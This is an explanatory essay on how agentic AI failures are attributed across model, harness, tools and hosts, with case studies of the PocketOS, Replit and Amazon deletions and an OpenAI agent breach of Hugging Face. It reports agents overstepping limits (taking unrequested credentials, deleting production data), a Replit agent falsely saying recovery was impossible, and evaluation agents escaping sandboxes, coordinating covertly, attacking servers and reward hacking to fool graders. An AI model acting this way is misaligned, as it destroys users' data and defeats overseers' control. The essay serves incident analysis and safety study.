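# Where the AI system ends when an agentic deployment fails: incident reports, liability and AI law

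## The parts of an agentic deployment and the questions asked when it fails

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it send messages, edit files, make payments and delete records, often without a person approving each step. When an agent causes harm, several firms have normally contributed. One trained the model, another wrote the software that drives it, a third hosts the data, and the company using the agent chose its settings and passwords. People summarizing the incident usually say that "the AI" did it. How many of these parts count as the AI affects whom the injured can claim against, which legal duties applied, and what engineers repair afterwards.

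An agentic deployment consists of a model, a harness, tools, credentials and backends, together with the people who configure and watch them. The parts are easiest to see in a single action. In this example, an invented company stores family photographs for the public. In June its staff created twenty test accounts for a demonstration. In July a support employee told the company's agent to "delete the test accounts from the June demo." A few seconds later the test accounts were gone, along with the accounts and photographs of 340 paying customers.

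### One tool call from start to finish

The company's software combines the employee's sentence with standing instructions, which the company wrote, and a list of available tools, and sends them all to a model. A model is the trained network that turns input into output; by itself it takes no action in the world. Here a separate AI company trained the model and runs it on its own servers, and the photo company pays for each call. The output is a few lines of structured text that name a tool, `delete_accounts`, and a condition that selects every account whose e-mail address contains the letters "test". That condition matches the twenty test accounts, but it also matches customers with the surname Testa in their address and a customer whose address begins with "greatestgran".

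Nothing has happened to any photograph yet, because other software has to carry out the request. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation, *How tool use works*, that the model "never runs anything on its own."

The software that receives it is the harness, also called scaffolding. A harness prompts the model, runs it in a loop, passes on its tool calls and enforces permissions. Model companies make some of the popular harnesses for programming, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and code-editor firms make others, such as Cursor's agent, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). In its glossary for Claude Code, Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The customer usually configures the harness, whoever wrote it. In Claude Code, a permission rule can deny a tool call,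 ask the user to approve it or allow it. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Suppose the photo company's harness works the same way and lets the request through because an engineer, responding to staff complaints about confirmation prompts, set `delete_accounts` to "allow" in the spring.

People often use "harness" more loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes a broad sense, everything except the model, from a narrow one, the layer that executes the agent's loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that in machine learning the word has also long meant a suite of evaluation tests. The broad sense is awkward after a failure because it gives the loop, the password and a contractor's delete function the same name.

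To delete anything, the agent needs a credential, a secret that a service uses to identify a caller and decide what that caller may do. The photo company's engineers left an administrator's token in the settings of the machine where the agent runs, and the tool reads it from there. The token belongs to the head of engineering, who is on holiday. Tools ordinarily get credentials this way. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, makes authorisation optional, and under it tools that communicate locally with the harness should take their credentials from the environment.

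A tool is a function or interface through which an agent reads or changes something outside itself. `delete_accounts` has no preview and no upper limit because a contractor wrote it two years earlier for staff who would look through a list before pressing the button. According to Anthropic, most tool calls go to functions like this, which the customer supplies and runs. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and a model company that also runs the tool cannot say that it only supplied text.

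The tool passes the instruction to the backend, which is the service, database or infrastructure that carries out what a tool call requests. Here it is a database that a hosting firm operates. It receives a valid command from a valid administrator and erases 360 accounts at once, with no grace period. The database returns a count, the harness passes it to the model, and the model outputs a message to the employee that the test accounts are gone. No call failed, so the photo company's monitoring software, which raises an alarm when calls fail, raises none, and customers start telephoning the next morning.

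The case is invented but not far-fetched: a coding agent deleted a production database belonging to the software company PocketOS in 2026.

### Who holds which record

Each party to the deletion has a log, and no log covers all of it.

| Who holds it | What the record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The instructions, the employee's request, the "test" condition and the count that came back, tied to a customer account | Whose credential the tool used, and which accounts the database erased |
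| Photo company | The harness's transcript, the tool's log and the monitoring data | How the model came to produce that condition, and any detail nobody chose to record |
| Hosting firm | An administrator's token deleting 360 accounts at 14:02 | Any sign of an agent |
| Customers | Missing photographs | Everything before that |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this split in general terms. The model company sees only what crosses its interface, and the affected service sees only actions and accounts, so neither can connect the harm to the deployment that caused it without the other. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An agent under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed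 odd activity in its evaluation, but the source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

The hosting firm's entry is misleading as well as incomplete, because it points to a woman who was on holiday. When an agent uses a person's credential, every downstream log shows that person acting, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) had already proposed a credential that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. Adoption appears limited. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper notes that this figure applies to deployments generally only if the sample is representative.

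Even a company's own records can lack information an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Suppose the photo company requires a manager's approval for any deletion of more than fifty accounts. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether a deletion followed the rule. Logs also often omit retries and handovers between agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft industry standard for such records, provides for the model's name and a conversation identifier, but operators must switch on recording of the messages' text. There is some progress on linking records across systems. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol documents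 a way to match traces from the harness through to downstream services.

Evidence also disappears over time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers an arrangement with no routine storage. An engineer who investigates in July would probably find the model company's record, but it might be gone by the time a lawyer first asks for it in October.

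### Cause, liability and classification

The customers' loss is an incident under the OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt. That definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, including harm to property. Because use is enough, the loss would count even if every part worked as its maker intended, as arguably happened here.

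The photo company will presumably write a post-mortem, an account of the failure, its causes and the changes that followed. Post-mortems often name a root cause. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes finding one as identifying which component caused the anomaly and when in the run it first appeared. By that standard, the best candidate is the model's "test" condition, because that was the first step at which the run departed from what the employee wanted.

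A contributing factor is broader than a cause: it is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. IFALPA's *Removal of causes in final reports* quotes this definition from the aviation rules of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The missing grace period at the hosting firm did not bring about the deletion, but it was a contributing factor because the photographs would have been recovered if there had been a thirty-day grace period. The "allow" rule, the administrator's token and the tool without a limit were also contributing factors. The same rules state that identifying a cause or a contributing factor does not imply fault or liability.

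That proviso is there because people confuse three questions about a failure: what caused it, who must pay or be punished (liability), and which legal duties applied to whom. The third depends on classification, that is, whether a thing is an "AI system" under some statute and whether a firm is its "provider". The word "responsible" can refer to any of them. Nian and colleagues want an audit to identify "the responsible component or responsibility chain". An engineer would take that to mean whatever caused the failure, but finding a faulty component doesn't settle who is liable, because a component cannot pay compensation.

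Each question needs a system boundary, the line a report, court or statute draws between the AI and its surroundings. Even writers with no money at stake draw it differently. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools, and treats lasting changes outside that system as "external state". Chocron and colleagues count the tools as part of the agent. Ezell and colleagues place the harness among the "system factors" and the tools among the "contextual" ones, but concede that the distinction is not always clear. The contractor's delete function is therefore part of the agent for Chocron and colleagues but part of its circumstances for Ezell and colleagues. Neither is wrong, since the first group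 wants to find an agent's owner and the second wants to sort possible repairs.

When people ask what caused a failure, they tend to draw the line according to what someone can fix. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), engineers assign a fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader that scores the run, and their choice determines the fix, such as further training for a model fault or a redesign for a harness fault. A wrong choice therefore wastes effort and leaves the fault in place. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. That conclusion doesn't give a rate, and Jarmak notes that the strength of the evidence varies by topic. At the photo company, a better model might have chosen a narrower condition,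 but a limit of fifty deletions would have stopped this failure whatever the model produced.

Liability depends on other things, chiefly who promised what to whom and who could have taken care. The customers dealt with the photo company, so a court hearing their claim might treat its whole service as one thing and never need to decide whether the harness or the model went wrong. Burgess (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. His "Downstream Principle" puts responsibility on whoever accepts an input and acts on it, so the model company is responsible for producing a reply and the agent's owner for carrying it out. The principle is a proposal about causal influence and binds no court. It also assumes that the owner can judge what it accepts. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Regulating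 autonomous and agentic AI*, because model developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models, while customers know their own uses but not the failure modes. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible to its regulator and give the other firms a share of responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge and control.

Classification comes before either, because the duties exist before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that others build on them, and gives different duties to a system's "provider" and its "deployer". Reed and colleagues note that the Act's deployer is the party using the system, whereas they use the word only for the intermediate firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose. The photo company is a deployer in the Act's sense, and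 may also be a provider because it assembled the agent itself. A firm can break a duty without harming anyone, and 340 people could lose their photographs even if the company met every duty.

So three findings about the same July afternoon could all be correct. An investigator might list the model's condition, the "allow" rule, the token, the tool and the missing grace period as causes. A court might order the photo company alone to compensate the customers. A regulator might find that the model company met every duty attached to its model. Problems arise when someone uses the answer to one question to settle another, for instance by arguing that the model company must pay because the model made the first mistake. That conclusion may be right, but it also requires a legal rule, which the engineering finding does not supply.

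### Five positions and three disputes

People who argue about agent failures tend to start from one of five places to draw the line:

- The model: the failure lies in what the trained network chose to output, and better training is the main remedy.
- The company: the failure lies in how the business running the agent handled permissions, credentials and backups.
- The whole system, as accident investigators see it: the failure arises from the parts and people in combination, and the inquiry continues until a stop rule, often unstated, ends the search for earlier causes.
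- The product: what counts is the thing a manufacturer sold, together with the components under its control.
- The statutory unit: what counts is whatever the relevant act defines, such as an "AI system" or a "general-purpose AI model".

The first three are mainly views about what caused the failure, though people often use them to address liability too. The product is a concept from liability law, and the statutory unit comes from regulation.

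They still disagree on three points. The first is whether a failure can be traced to a single part, since the "test" condition and the tool did harm only in combination. The second is whether the loss falls on the party that could have prevented it. That party might be the hosting firm, which could have built in a grace period, or the engineer who switched off the confirmation prompts. The third is whether one report can serve both learning and liability, since the photo company's engineers would write a franker post-mortem if they knew that the customers' lawyers would never read it.

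## How the parties to a failure describe it

The 2026 deletion at PocketOS is unusually easy to study because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts within days. They agree on most of the events but disagree about whose failure it was.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a harness made by the US company Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The sequence of events comes mainly from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an article that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane,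 posted on X on 25 April.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage attached to a service. It searched for a credential it could use to do this and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the volume with one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, meaning the live data, and the backups were deleted with it.

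On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of these customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. On Monday 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, and the restoration was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

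Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion cascaded to PocketOS's own backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway restored.

Some retellings get the date of the deletion wrong. The blogger wowhow, in *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds*, gives 25 April, the day Crane published. Crane wrote on that day, a Saturday, about "yesterday afternoon", so the deletion happened on the 24th.

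Nine conditions were contributing factors in the aviation sense. In the order in which they took effect:

1. A credential mismatch interrupted a routine staging task.
2. The model's output called for deleting a volume, which nobody had requested, with no check on whether production used that volume.
3. A long-lived token lay in an unrelated file that the agent could read.
4. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, although PocketOS had created it only to manage domains.
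5. Cursor ran the command, apparently with no person approving it. The rules against destructive commands were text in the model's instructions and blocked nothing.
6. Railway's API deleted the volume at once, without the 48-hour undo period that its dashboard offered.
7. The same command put the volume's backups out of PocketOS's reach.
8. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.
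9. Railway took until Monday to recover the data, and for more than thirty hours could not say whether it would.

Crane and Railway both report conditions 3, 4 and 6. Both also say that access to the backups was lost, but they explain the loss differently. The evidence for conditions 1 and 2 comes largely from Crane's account of what the agent did.

Condition 5 is the weakest, because Crane never states whether PocketOS had let Cursor run commands without approval. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, concluded from Cursor's documentation that PocketOS must have switched the approval step off. But the passage it cites is about third-party tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and this agent sent its command straight to Railway's API. The setting clearly matters to Cursor, because when another user reported a similar loss in the forum thread *Production Data Loss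 Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the reply on Cursor's behalf included a question about whether commands had been set to run automatically.

### Four accounts of one deletion

Two public databases also recorded the case. A human editor compiled the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1469*, from press reports. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, belongs to a monitor that collects news automatically, and the OECD labels the entry's summary and reasoning as AI-generated.

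| Account | Cursor and the model | Railway | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Cursor's safeguards failed; he leaves the model's share for a later article | Worst at fault, for its API, tokens and backups | A customer that did what vendors advise |
| Abdelwahab, for Railway | The agent's interpretation of its task drifted | The API worked as designed, and Railway has changed the design | Held a token with more access than the work required |
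| AI Incident Database | Developers, and also implicated systems | Its API is an implicated "AI system"; the company has no role | Both deployer and harmed party |
| OECD | The agent misinterpreted a routine task | Absent | Harmed party |

Crane asks readers to see the event "as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He stresses that PocketOS was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so that no vendor could reply that he should have bought a better one. His list omits his own company, which The Daily WTF also blamed for leaving a key in its code, not absorbing the documentation on backups, and relying on one host for both the data and the copies. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that when critics on social media made a similar point about access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." He is probably right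 about what PocketOS intended, but his answer is less convincing as a description of the agent's permissions, since an agent can use whatever it can read.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers several levels of access, including the right one, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating one and found that even the narrowest token can do anything within one environment. If so, any token that could manage production domains could also delete production volumes, and Railway had no scope that fit PocketOS's purpose. A narrower token would still have limited the damage to one environment.

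Abdelwahab attributes the deletion itself mainly to the agent. He writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, "and that interpretation can drift", and that it often doesn't know accurately what a command will destroy. Yet the main fix he reports is to Railway's own software. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already did, and the customer can undo them in that time. This delay would have made Friday's deletion reversible whatever the model had produced. His claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is too broad. An agent with the wrong token could still take a service offline, although the customer could bring it back.

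Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete. A commentator writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly called this a misunderstanding, since APIs exist so that programs can act without a person present. The delay avoids that objection because automated scripts keep working. The commentator also doubted that narrower tokens would fully fix the problem, because an agent that lacks the right token may look for a better one, as this one did.

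Railway's repair doesn't prove that Railway caused the loss, because a hosting company can change its API within a week but can't retrain Claude. Anthropic and Anysphere were best placed to explain conditions 2 and 5, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either by the time the data was recovered. Writers with less at stake have tended to attribute the failure to several parties. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs AI-related losses as an insurer might, finds two layers at which nothing technical enforced the ban on touching production: the agent could reach a broad token, and one deletion removed both the data and the backups. PocketOS had stored the token, and Railway had designed the backups.

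The OECD summary omits all of this, including the token and the host, and attributes the deletion to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task". It also reports a "30-hour outage", but thirty hours was how long Crane had been waiting for Railway's answer when he wrote. He had already restored the old backup by then. The entry lists real estate among the industries affected, presumably because of the word "rental". The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. Still, someone using the monitor to find out why agents delete databases would learn from this entry only that an agent had made a mistake.

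### What the agent's confession can show

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the answer. The agent began by quoting a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive. It then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called the answer "the agent on the record, in writing", and most press coverage quoted it.

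The text is decent evidence that certain rules had reached the model. Crane reports that the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his own project's rules, and anyone with the full transcript could check. That supports condition 5, since it means the command ran even though the instructions were present.

The model's answer is poor evidence of why it produced the command. A language model answers such a question by generating plausible text from the conversation so far, which by then contained the rules, the deletion and a question from an unhappy customer. The Daily WTF therefore argues that the answer is not an explanation at all. That may go slightly too far, because the answer could happen to be right, and a mistaken belief that the volume belonged to staging does fit the events. But a false explanation would have sounded just as plausible. Reasoning the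 model wrote before the deletion, or repeated runs of the same situation, would be better evidence, but Crane's article contains neither. Futurism similarly pointed out that his account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

The longest rule in the confession forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the deletion was not a git command. Crane doesn't address this mismatch. The agent applies the rule by analogy, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push". The analogy is sensible, but a person reading the rule literally could say that it didn't apply. The confession therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Crane's claim that the agent had admitted breaking every safety rule it was given.

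### Replit and Amazon

An earlier case gives a more direct reason to distrust agents' reports about themselves. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, which supplies both the agent and the platform that runs its customers' apps. He had declared a code freeze, which bars any change in production. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent's answer was that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data himself, but he might have given up on it if he had believed the answer.

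The agent produced a confession here too, including a claim to have panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not rely on it in his post of 20 July, which NDTV (2025) reproduced. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit had been using the same database for preview, testing and production. It began separating development databases from production ones that weekend. Unlike the code freeze, which was an instruction to the agent, this separation limits what the agent can reach.

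Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. However, the agent can still change the structure of the development database, for instance by deleting a table, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the app. The user can therefore protect the live data by reviewing the changes before publishing. Masad could hardly have blamed another vendor, since his company ran both the agent and the database. That may be why this case produced less argument than PocketOS about where the failure lay.

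Amazon and some of its own staff disagreed about an outage in mid-December 2025. One system of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). They said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

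Amazon twice blamed permissions rather than AI. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had wider permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The next day it published a reply attributing the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", which it said could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or with manual action. In the reply, Amazon described a brief interruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It did not deny there that Kiro made the changes, and it did not address the reported plan to delete the environment.

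Amazon's two statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times quoted the company as saying that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing service. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if a second incident happened outside AWS, or had no consequences that Amazon would count.

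Amazon is right that anyone holding that role could have deleted the environment. Gizmodo replied, also correctly, that a person could have made the same error but didn't. The deletion resulted from both the permission and the agent's plan, and "user error" covers only the permission. It is also unclear whether the user is the engineer who let Kiro proceed or whoever configured the role. According to employees, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Because it sells Kiro, Amazon has a reason to prefer an explanation based on permissions, but it has also seen the logs, which its outside critics have not.

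In the OECD's monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records Amazon's explanation but calls the tool's autonomous actions "central" and describes a malfunction involving "unauthorized changes". If the engineer had the permissions and allowed the agent to act, the changes were authorised under the system's access controls.

Descriptions can also change before anyone outside sees them. In March 2026, after further outages, Amazon prepared a document for an internal meeting that cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The reference might have been removed to correct an error or out of tact, but an investigator who read only the final version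 would not know that an earlier draft had mentioned AI.

### How the fields of an incident database draw a boundary

Incident databases record accounts like these in fields that people can search and count. The AI Incident Database's editors' guide, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), defines an incident as a harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". Each entry names the AI systems implicated, who developed and deployed them, and whom they harmed.

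The entry for PocketOS lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers. Because the maker of the harness and the maker of the model share one role, the field cannot show which of them a given fault belongs to. There is no field for a host. Railway ran the API that deleted the data, but the entry gives the company no role. The list of implicated AI systems instead includes "Railway API" and "Railway API volumes". Neither is an AI system, since Railway's API carries out commands from any authenticated program in the same way. But an editor who thought the API mattered had few other places to put it, and leaving it out would have made the structured record as incomplete as the OECD's.

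The AI Incident Database assigns a firm's role separately for each incident. Its *PocketOS* page lists the company as both a deployer and a harmed party. Its *Cursor* page lists Cursor as a developer in the PocketOS case and as a deployer in an April 2025 case, in which its customer support bot invented a login policy. This is reasonable, but a count of incidents by deployer will mix companies that harmed others with companies that mainly harmed themselves. The labels also don't determine anyone's role under the EU's AI Act.

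Software filled in other fields of the PocketOS entry using a classification scheme developed at MIT. It recorded "AI" as the entity that the reports present as the main cause, and classified the case under a lack of capability or robustness. The entry therefore implicates Railway's API but gives AI as the main cause. Someone searching for credential or backup failures would have to read the description, where the editor mentioned the token.

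Researchers who build on such databases add their own rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) coded 1,901 incidents to compare them with what companies disclose. It counts a deployer or provider as implicated if the firm files reports with the US securities regulator, but it excludes upstream providers. A company that supplies a model for another firm's product would apparently not be counted, even where the coders had recorded its role. This may suit a study of disclosure, but the resulting totals are a poor measure of how often models contribute to harm.

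Two proposals would have incident databases record more. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) observes that the established databases have no explicit field for how an agent's failure came about. Its own registry makes such fields mandatory and marks them as missing where the sources don't support an answer. The rule on missing answers matters because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, databases built from news articles lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. All three reports attached to the PocketOS entry are press stories, and one of them, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), largely retells Crane's article. Even with more fields to fill in, the editor would not have known whether Cursor had been running commands without approval.

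*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a form for people who report incidents directly. It covers details they might know: a system's autonomy, its connections to outside tools and APIs, and its interactions with other systems, including non-AI systems. A reporter could list Railway's API there without calling it an AI system. Reporters would also mark each implicated system as the "main contributing system" or as another contributor, and Crane and Railway would probably have filled in that part differently.

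## The view that the failure lies in the model

Railway's new 48-hour delay protects only Railway's customers. A company that keeps its data with another host may well use the same Claude model whose output led PocketOS's agent to search for a token. People who locate agent failures in the model start from cases like this. They argue that training gives a model dispositions, or tendencies to produce certain kinds of output in certain situations, and that the model keeps these wherever it is used. Customers can set permissions and add warnings, but only the developer can train a disposition away, at least if it hasn't released the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

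On this view, the model's output was at fault, and the harness, tools and backends merely carried it out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this position on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. He described "a total failure of alignment training", the training meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend. He called this the failure that matters most, although he also saw total failures of infrastructure and supervision.

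The breach is the best evidence for the view because OpenAI both trained and ran the models, so it could search its training records for the origin of the agents' behavior. Nobody has published anything comparable about PocketOS.

### What the agents did

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, two models took part. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and never intended to release. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers but which ran here with reduced safeguards.

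The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measure skill at attacking software. To solve each one, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the most the models could do.

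The behaviour began earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not open. It tried to get past the block and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the same service to reach the internet. Their activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI closed the routes it had identified, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, with a new message board that worked differently.

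Agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, with the help of credentials that users had left publicly exposed. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. IM1 agents did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

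### Why they attacked

The first explanation was that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) gave this explanation on 22 July and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said the model "didn't deviate from" the fundamental goal it was set. If he is right, the fault lies largely in the instructions.

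A month later two outside groups gave a different account. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' conduct from 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had earned the flag by the intended method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

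They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI reports that its version never checked the method, so the attack could not have raised anyone's score.

This makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading harder to defend. An agent that was merely literal about its goal would hand in the flag and stop. These agents expected their method to count against them and tried to disguise it, in part by trying to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI has not published the prompt, so the exact instructions are unknown, but the agents' reasoning shows that they thought the method mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that he saw no sign of an attempt to mislead users. That claim is better supported, since OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers as opposed to automated graders.

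The agents' written reasoning contains objections too. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," then wrote, "Yet goal solution." Another paused over concerns about harming real infrastructure, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some refused outright: "clearly unethical. We won't." Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that METR's search found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and that none did.

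All this is better evidence than the PocketOS confession, because the models produced it before acting. It still doesn't directly show what caused the output. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that summer's incidents, treats such text as an account that an agent gives, since research has found that written reasoning can misstate what produced an answer. For at least some of the agents, the text does rule out the simplest excuse, that nothing in the model's processing registered a limit. The refusals also show that the disposition was probabilistic, since agents built on the same kind of model responded differently to the same sort of message.

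### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training runs for the origin of the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The weakness is that a grader may score only the result. OpenAI describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In its reasoning, it had considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

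In another training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social media site, but the interface had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like these, which can reinforce the behaviour.

OpenAI then measured how common this was and found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment rose during a training run that contributed to IM1. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. The company thinks this grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

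The link between these trends and the July incident is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't demonstrated it. The company writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". A proper test would be to train the same model again without the faulty rewards and see whether it still attacked, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. A model that becomes more capable during training would also find more ways around its restrictions, whatever the grader rewarded.

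*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives some experimental support for this view. It describes a simple training environment in which a model can earn reward by cheating. Models that learned to cheat there became more misaligned on separate tests, which replicates an earlier finding. The misalignment spread less when the environment was harder to cheat, and when the model was told during training that the shortcut was acceptable ("inoculation prompting"), so that it didn't learn to cheat against instructions. A habit learned on one kind of task can therefore turn up in another, and how far it spreads depends on the developer's training choices. The environment is much simpler than anything OpenAI uses, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

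The evaluation itself was the other half of the explanation. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and it let some reason for far longer than its products allow.

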